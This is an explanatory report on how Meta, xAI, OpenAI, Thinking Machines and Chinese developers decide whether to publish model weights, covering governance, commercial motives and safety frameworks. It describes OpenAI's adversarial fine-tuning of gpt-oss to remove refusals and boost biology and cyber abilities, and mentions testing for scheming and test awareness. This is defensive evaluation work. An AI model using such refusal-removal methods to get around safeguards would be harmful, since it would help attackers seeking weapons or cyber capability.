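Employees can also report a breach of the rules. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the safety policy it published in April 2026, promises confidential reporting and protection from retaliation. Meta's internal governance staff see every report, and so do two executives, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the chief AI officer. Those two executives are responsible for approving releases, so a complaint that one of them had approved a dangerous model would also go to that person.

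An employee with access to the weights could also leak them, and Zuckerberg's votes would do nothing to prevent that.

### From Behemoth to a closed Muse Spark

In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sold access to their models. A year later he was less committed to open release.

In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training. Critics alleged that Meta had trained the models on test questions, but one of the company's AI executives denied it. Zuckerberg later conceded that Llama 4 had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

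He responded by reorganising Meta's AI work. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Wang and other senior members of the division had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta had already delayed Behemoth because it performed poorly in internal tests. The newspaper reported no decision and said that such a change would need Zuckerberg's approval. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed. It did not release Behemoth.

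Later that month Zuckerberg published a paper on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Decoder inferred from it that Meta would probably not publish its most advanced models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* connected the shift to competition, noting that Zuckerberg had defended open release before Meta felt it was falling behind and began spending billions to catch up. Pineau and LeCun, the main advocates of publishing Llama 2, left Meta in 2025.

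Meta launched the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

By then Meta had put in writing who could approve releases. Under its framework, the chief AI officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk will approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. A later passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment, so the director may not be able to approve a model alone. The board provides oversight. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* likewise described Wang as the person who drove AI decisions at Meta. But Zuckerberg could replace Wang, and Zuckerberg himself announced the next change of direction.

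### How Meta came to open Muse Spark

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg said on Instagram that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its latest model. He also announced Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models for laptops, trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. In a 6,500-word essay published the same day and quoted in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (Sunil, 2026), Zuckerberg rejected the argument that the dangers of AI justify putting it in the hands of very few people. He also urged the US government to ease restrictions on training data, which he said put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

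He did not commit Meta to publishing every model's weights. When the company released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Wang called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Meta released the open version of 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Three days earlier, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed.

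Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its best models, for safety and capability reasons, but would keep publishing good ones. Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) carried a report calling this the complete opposite of what Zuckerberg had said five weeks earlier. On a podcast in September, Zuckerberg had described some laboratories as "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", and called that "quite dangerous".

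Meta's closed release of Muse Wonder contradicts Zuckerberg's remarks less than it seems to, because he was criticising companies that keep their best models from the public altogether. He also said in the same interview that not everything Meta did was open source. Still, he was more worried about a few laboratories controlling powerful AI than about wide access to it, and hosted access leaves control with the company that runs the servers.

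No published account describes a debate over Muse Spark 1.2 like the one over Llama 2. Zuckerberg announced the release and Wang defended its limits, but it is unclear which of them proposed the release or whether anyone objected.

### What Musk promised and what xAI published

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out with its leaders. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its founding promise to develop AI openly for everyone's benefit. OpenAI replied on 5 March by publishing old emails in which he had agreed that it should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Musk's company xAI had not published the weights of its chatbot, Grok, so he could be accused of hypocrisy.

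On 11 March Musk announced on X that xAI would open-source Grok that week. xAI published Grok-1 six days later. The model had 314 billion parameters, so few people had the hardware to run it. The published version dated from October 2023, before xAI had trained it for conversation. Later in March, xAI announced an improved model, Grok-1.5, but did not publish its weights.

Musk later said xAI's general rule was to publish each model once its successor was fully available. The table compares his promises with Meta's about Muse Spark.

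| Date of promise | Model | Promised timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | Grok-1 | That week | Published on 17 March 2024 |
| February 2025 | Grok 2 | Once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months | Published on 23 August 2025 |
| 23 August 2025 | Grok 3 | In about six months | Unclear whether xAI met the date |
| 8 April 2026 | A later version of Muse Spark | No date, only a hope | Published on 15 October 2026 |
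| 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | In the coming weeks | Published 66 days later |

xAI published Grok 2's weights when the model was a year old and the company was already offering Grok 4. The release kept Musk's promise but gave competitors little they couldn't get elsewhere.

Musk made another promise under pressure in July 2026. Researchers had found that Grok Build, a programming tool, was uploading users' entire code collections to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent about 27,800 times as much data as the task needed. On 14 July Musk promised to delete the data and to publish the tool's code after a security audit. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI by then, published the code within three days. SpaceX released a tool's code rather than a model's weights, but as with Grok-1, Musk answered public criticism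 by promising openness and delivered within days.

Musk founded and controlled xAI, and he made these promises himself. It isn't clear who else took part in the decisions. Once a founder has announced a release to millions of followers, an employee who wants to delay it must ask him to break a public promise as well as change his mind.

### Commercial and stated reasons

Zuckerberg has given three main reasons for publishing weights: outside developers improve the models, Meta avoids depending on its rivals, and more people benefit from AI. Each reason has some merit, but none explains all of Meta's decisions.

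The argument that open release speeds up improvement looked strongest in 2024. The largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks, and Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that Meta would probably have taken much longer to catch up without open release. But the same approach produced the disappointing Llama 4, and Meta then recovered with closed models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, just over a year after Meta reorganised its AI work. Outside help may speed up development, but Meta's spending on researchers and computers seems to have mattered more.

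Independence from rivals is a more personal concern for Zuckerberg. Apple and Google control the app stores through which most people get Meta's apps, and he has long resented their rules. In his 2024 essay he wrote that Meta must avoid "a competitor's closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build". Meta could do that by training its own model and keeping it private. Publishing the model also makes it harder for one or two companies to dominate the market, which serves Meta's commercial interests as much as anyone's freedom. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg's plan was to make good models free so that nobody could build a monopoly by selling them.

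Publishing Llama widened access. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. But Meta's licences also protect it from rivals that might profit from its work. Muse Spark Open's licence requires some businesses to make a separate agreement with Meta, and products built on the model must display a "Built with Muse" label. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, writes that the agreement is for companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have made more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month across the whole business, which would affect far fewer companies. Both descriptions suggest Meta wants individuals and small firms to use the model for free but expects a share if a large company makes money from it.

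Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that giving models away was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. Zuckerberg argued that Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models cost it few sales. That was less true by 2026. Meta had launched a personal agent, also called Muse, with a paid subscription for heavy users, and Zuckerberg reportedly planned to take a small cut of the transactions it handled. As Meta finds more ways to charge for its best model, it stands to lose more revenue by publishing the weights.

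Competition also gave Meta a reason to publish weights in 2026. Many businesses wanted open models that weren't Chinese, and most of Meta's American rivals sold only closed ones. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors, and that its commitment to openness gave it an argument for government support. Publishing its second-best model let Meta pursue these aims while keeping Muse Wonder to itself.

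These motives can coexist. Zuckerberg may sincerely believe his essays, and a company that cared only about revenue might not publish any models. But the timing of the releases is the best evidence that commercial motives often determine whether a model is published, since a company that cared only about access would publish its newest one. Meta published Llama 2 when it was behind and had little to lose, moved towards closed models once it had spent billions on catching up, and opened Muse Spark 1.2 after it had something better to sell. Musk's rule of publishing a model after its successor arrives means that xAI also has something better to sell by the time it publishes.

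### Did safety evidence change any of the decisions?

The clearest case of testing affecting a release is the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, though Meta cited a lack of testing rather than a bad result. Executives worried about misuse of Llama 2 as a whole, but the surviving accounts don't mention a test that changed anyone's mind. Behemoth's reported problem was poor performance. Grok-1 came out six days after Musk's promise, too soon for new testing to have had much influence.

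Meta's decisions about Muse Spark are harder to judge because the company had written rules by then. The April 2026 framework covers chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each it describes threat scenarios. In one, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Meta tests a model before adding safeguards and gives it one of three ratings:

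- **Moderate or lower:** The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, so Meta may release it.
- **High:** Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta may release it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Even continued development then requires safeguards.

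These rules are stricter in one respect than a test of marginal risk, because they measure risk against what attackers could do without any general-purpose AI. A dangerous Chinese model that anyone can already download wouldn't by itself make Meta's model count as safe. The rules are also flexible, because Meta's own staff judge what counts as a substantial contribution and whether the safeguards are good enough.

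Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that, after testing, the company could not rule out a high risk rating for either cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks if the model had no safeguards. Meta released version 1.1 because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to published weights, because some of the safeguards work only on Meta's own servers. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique of the previous version of Meta's rules, pointed out that the rules' examples of safeguards included filters and restrictions by location. It took this to mean that Meta would offer a dangerous model only through an API, without releasing its weights.

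Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave the model more safety training so that it would better resist misuse without those outside protections. Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only one point compared with version 1.2. But users can still remove this training by fine-tuning the model. The documentation recommends adding further guardrails, but someone planning an attack wouldn't add them.

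Meta said that the model met the thresholds for release and showed strong safeguards in the categories it measured. It published some results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report soon. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether the model would keep its moderate rating after someone removed its safety training. If it would, Meta could reasonably publish the model whatever users did to it, but a rating that depended on that training was much less secure. The announcement also cites a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may have changed since April.

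On most tasks, Muse Spark Open probably gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. Lambert places it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that had been available for two or three months. In the test results that Riley reports, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding benchmark and Meta's model scored 76.4. Muse Spark Open was better than every listed rival at choosing and using software tools, a skill that could also help an attacker.

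Safety work therefore changed the model Meta published, and it may have contributed to the 66-day wait. There is no sign that it changed the decision to publish, which Zuckerberg had announced before Meta reported any results for the open version. He could have cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly, but doing so would have hurt his reputation somewhat.

Meta may have kept Muse Wonder's weights private for safety reasons. Wang cited safety, but he cited capability in the same sentence, and Meta had an obvious commercial reason to keep its best model closed. Wang did not say whether Muse Wonder had failed the test for open release or whether Meta had ever considered publishing it.

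## How did OpenAI and Thinking Machines decide a model was safe to publish?

Zuckerberg announced the open release of Muse Spark 1.2 before Meta had reported any tests of the open version. OpenAI also promised an open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, before it had finished testing it. But in July 2025 it postponed the release to run more safety tests, and later published a detailed account of them. Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, tested its model Inkling in a similar way in 2026. Each company compared its model with models that anyone could already download and concluded that publishing its own would add little risk.

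### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about releasing model weights. He wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it wasn't the highest priority (quoted in full in Willison, 2025). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the recent success of DeepSeek's open models.

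Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He said the model would go through the company's usual safety process, plus "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman attributed the delay to a research result he called "unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he announced another delay so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the open-model project, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI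 could not retire the model later, as it can with hosted models (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

Moonshot published a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second delay, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. But OpenAI's published results include comparisons with Kimi K2, so it did continue safety testing.

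OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after announcing the second delay. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States.

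### Who had the final say on gpt-oss

Altman announced both delays, but it is unclear who first proposed them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it had updated in April 2025, gives the chief executive or someone he designates the final decision on any release.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can decide without it. Under the policy, the group cannot "filibuster" a release by refusing to finish its review.

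The board can reverse the chief executive's decision. When OpenAI made the board's safety committee independent of management, it announced that the committee, along with the full board, had the authority to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, described a weaker power to Fortune (2025), saying it could "request delays". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release.

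### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that refusal rates describe only the released version, which attackers can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves to make it as dangerous as they could.

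They wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the High level in OpenAI's policy. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important software flaws automatically. The policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the team judged gpt-oss too far from High in that area for retraining to matter.

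The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The test had four steps:

1. The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It almost stopped refusing, and its general ability hardly changed.
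2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles. They blocked websites that contained the solutions so that the model couldn't look them up.
4. They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

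### What the retrained models could do

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The table shows its results on OpenAI's four main biology tests. A "strong expert" scored better than about 80% of the specialists tested.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Better | Worse | About level with all three |
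| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% for a strong expert | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Worse | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

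On four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek.

Cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss. On professional-level puzzles, the model's gain was within the margin of error, and it finished about three points behind o3. Without hints, every model scored zero on five simulated networks. gpt-oss managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Practice on hacking puzzles didn't fix these general weaknesses.

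An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Much of the reasoning relies on a comparison with o3. If o3 is below High and the retrained gpt-oss is generally weaker, gpt-oss should be below High too. This inference holds only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly and the tests rank models by how much they would help an attacker.

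The biology result was close. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, described o3 as close to the High threshold and noted that it had already beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the result depended heavily on that one test. OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

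The study probably didn't find the worst case, because its training data was fairly small and its tools were basic. The team also didn't restore the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a determined attacker might try to. OpenAI's own policy treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better methods.

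OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in training, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on the model not being capable enough to be very dangerous, since OpenAI had no safeguard that would reliably survive retraining.

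### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question its authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

Several of these changes made the test harder to pass by accident. OpenAI added more training on finding errors in laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, a test based on procedures that aren't available online, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. It also tried better supporting software for the hacking tests and reported which failures were refusals and which showed a lack of ability.

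OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test then measured the same skill.
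- OpenAI also declined to test whether an attacker could use an open model to fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. It said its closed models rarely refused these test questions anyway, so the result would reveal little.

The reviewers had no vote on the release. METR wrote that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR did not evaluate the merits of publishing the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to the draft paper, which METR said didn't change its conclusions.

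METR also asked what score would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with other models, but not how close it came to a High rating.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Even a compressed copy needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, so few individuals could run it at home.

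Thinking Machines described its assessment two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Its own staff tested what Inkling knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. They also tested it with direct requests for harmful content, and compared its responses to harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages.

Four outside organisations received the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

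The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate what Inkling could do in the worst case, and concluded from all three kinds of testing that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. At least one open rival beat Inkling on every ability test for which the card lists an open rival's score. On a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, for example, Inkling scored 63.8% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But the card lists no audio scores for open rivals, and no dangerous-capability scores for the versions of Inkling whose refusals the company had suppressed. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss are much easier to check.

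Inkling scored 78% on FORTRESS, a test of how models respond to adversarial requests for harmful help, which was better than Kimi K2.5 (54.1%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (36%). These scores are useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but they give little indication of what could happen if someone retrained the model to stop refusing.

### Widening access as defences improve

For future models, Thinking Machines proposes to ask both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once organisations can fix those flaws quickly. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but each group that gains access could include someone who misuses them.

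The company's approach is to widen access in stages. It might begin with a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers or access for vetted defenders. At each stage, it would choose the most open option the evidence supports. The company could still reverse its decision during these early stages, as Z.ai could in its staged release of GLM-5.3.

Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on launch day, without going through these stages in public. It previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, the same day but held back the weights until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It published them by the end of the month.

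Thinking Machines adds that a model it holds back today may become safe to publish later. Defenders may have fixed the flaws the model would exploit, so attackers could do less harm with it. Or a rival may have published something just as dangerous, in which case the company's own release would add less harm, though the public would be no safer than before.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

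Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with the models and tools available at the time. This baseline changes, so the same model can look riskier in one month than in the next.

The case for publishing gpt-oss became stronger partly because other companies had published their models first. SecureBio compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

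Many small additions can also add up to a large one. Suppose a model that scores 60 on some test is dangerous, the best open model scores 40, and developers agree that a gain of less than five points is insignificant. If each new release scores four points higher than the last, the fifth reaches 60, yet every developer can correctly say that its own model added little.

Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold for biology reflects absolute risk because its baseline is the tools available in 2021, which newer open models can't change. Meta's baseline is similarly a world without general-purpose AI, whereas under DeepSeek's 2026 policy, the baseline is the strongest open rival.

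But an exception in OpenAI's policy weakens the protection its fixed thresholds offer. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

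Open releases can also help developers build the next open model. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. A comparison between Inkling and Kimi K2.5 uses Kimi as a baseline, even though Kimi's release helped make Inkling possible.

The baseline for cyberattacks has risen quickly. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. About a year later, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. A reassuring comparison can therefore go out of date within about a year, though these results don't show that gpt-oss contributed to the change.

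The main reply to these worries is that withholding a model offers little protection if attackers can download an equally good one. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, someone seeking help with a biological weapon could have used Kimi K2 instead, while researchers and small businesses would have gone without a useful American model. A single developer can't stop the baseline from rising by refusing to publish.

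The reply is persuasive when two models are interchangeable, but similar test scores don't prove that they are. gpt-oss-120b is several times smaller than DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, so more people can afford to run and retrain it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that ease of use could affect marginal risk and that their scores didn't measure it. Thinking Machines said it had considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or handling of images and audio could make harmful abilities easier to use.

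Attackers can also combine models. If two models each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will be right 84% of the time. An attacker who can check the answers therefore gains from the second model even though it is no better than the first. In OpenAI's biology tests, no open model was consistently the best, so attackers might well have gained from using several.

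For gpt-oss, the comparison with o3 is therefore better evidence than the comparison with open rivals, because it suggests that the model was below a fixed level of danger, whatever other companies had published. Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk, meaning the risk Inkling would add to that of existing open models, so how reassuring its conclusion is depends on how safe those models are.

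### Could either company have refused?

If the retrained gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI's policy would have required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before release. The policy suggests training models to refuse, monitoring users and limiting access to trusted people. None of these would work reliably on a model that anyone can download and retrain. A High result should therefore have stopped the release, unless OpenAI had found another safeguard or used the exception for rivals' models.

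Altman, or someone he designated, would have had to accept that result. He had promised the model publicly and had already postponed it twice, so cancelling it would have been embarrassing. The July delay shows that he would accept some embarrassment for testing, but a delay is much easier to accept than a cancellation. If he had published anyway, the board could have overruled him, but that power was hard to use. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned within days.

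OpenAI could realistically have refused to publish the model over biological risks, because o3 was close to the High threshold. It was much less likely to refuse over cybersecurity, where even its strongest released models were well below High.

The advisory group's one favourable conclusion also covered later models. OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case study when it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss for classifying content. It reasoned that the earlier results still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

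At Thinking Machines, Murati would presumably have had to accept a decision not to publish Inkling, but the model card doesn't name who approved it. Unless the company found an unexpected danger, such as one involving audio, Inkling was unlikely to fail a comparison with open models that already outperformed it. Thinking Machines is training more powerful successors, and if one outperforms every open model, the company won't be able to justify publishing it on the same grounds.

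## Who decides whether leading Chinese models are published?

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and it roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best closed models, on mathematics and programming tests. Its MIT licence let anyone copy, change or sell it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because R1 led investors to think that good models might need fewer Nvidia chips.

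It is unclear who approved the release. The most likely person is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who controlled the company and had explained six months earlier why he wanted to publish its models.

### Liang's control and his reasons for openness

Liang made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, and the fund paid for DeepSeek when he founded it in 2023. By May 2024 he held about 84% of DeepSeek through two other companies. Like Zuckerberg at Meta, he could outvote everyone else, but he had no stock market investors to consider. He seems to have kept that control after raising money from outsiders. A Yicai headline from 19 November 2026 reported that a very large funding round had 31 investors and that Liang was still in charge.

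In July 2024 Liang told Waves, a Chinese business publication, that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI had been unable to stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned. He also believed that publishing would help the company recruit researchers, because they enjoy seeing other people build on their work, and that DeepSeek would lose very little by publishing.

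These reasons concern competition and recruitment, and barely address misuse. Giving misuse so little weight was easier to defend in 2024, when DeepSeek's models were well behind the best closed ones. Liang also had less need than most founders to charge for access, because High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek.

DeepSeek later made his preference a general commitment, stating in a description of its models that it released "all model weights" under the MIT licence. The statement included no exception for a model that proved dangerous.

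DeepSeek may have tested R1 for misuse before publishing it, but its main safety assessment appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the release. The company judged that R1 without outside filters was about as safe as GPT-4o, and that adding filters made it safer. It also acknowledged that users could remove the model's own protections by fine-tuning it.

### Who approved Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

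By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were publishing powerful models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks of Chinese AI. Two of the strongest, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out that summer.

It isn't clear who approved either the Moonshot or the Z.ai release. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, runs the company, but Alibaba is a large investor and makes competing models. Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its investors include state-backed funds, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies therefore have more outsiders who could object than DeepSeek had when it published R1. It isn't known whether any of them objected.

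More is known about the timing of releases. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after security partners had tested the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next major model after K3, through an API 12 days before publishing the weights. That left outsiders little time to find a serious problem and persuade Moonshot to act on it.

### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

In September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 posed a serious cyberattack risk, because it gave attackers abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview.

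Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and because the warning helped justify its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But independent tests support much of the technical case, including Epoch AI's, which used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

These results show what the model can do when skilled testers direct it, not whether criminals have used it or whether it has helped attackers more than defenders.

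One reply to Anthropic is that Z.ai gave defenders a head start by letting security partners test the model first. Tse and colleagues, whose contributors include Z.ai staff, praise this arrangement. Another is that defenders can use the weights to search their own software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company. DeepSeek made a similar argument in its December policy, according to ChinaTechNews.

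Z.ai could not easily reply, as other developers do, that attackers already had something just as good. The best open model for cyberattacks before GLM-5.3 was probably Z.ai's own GLM-5.2, so Z.ai was itself improving what attackers could download.

### What the Chinese government has and hasn't decided

Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes China's leaders as seemingly surprised by their developers' success. This suggests that the government may not have approved DeepSeek's release of R1, although Liang attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, that day. Afterwards the country's leaders invited prominent AI figures to high-level Communist Party meetings, urged local governments to adopt AI faster, and promised new AI laws.

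Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight development, though other factors had also contributed. They warned that this support might not continue.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in AI. Companies can learn from this what the leadership wants, but not whether they may publish a particular model. Reuters has reported meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their models.

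Limits on overseas access would affect open models much more than hosted ones. A company can refuse foreign accounts on its own servers, but it can't keep published weights inside China, because anyone who downloads them there can send them abroad. If officials insisted on keeping a model from foreigners, its developer would in practice have to withhold the weights from Chinese users too.

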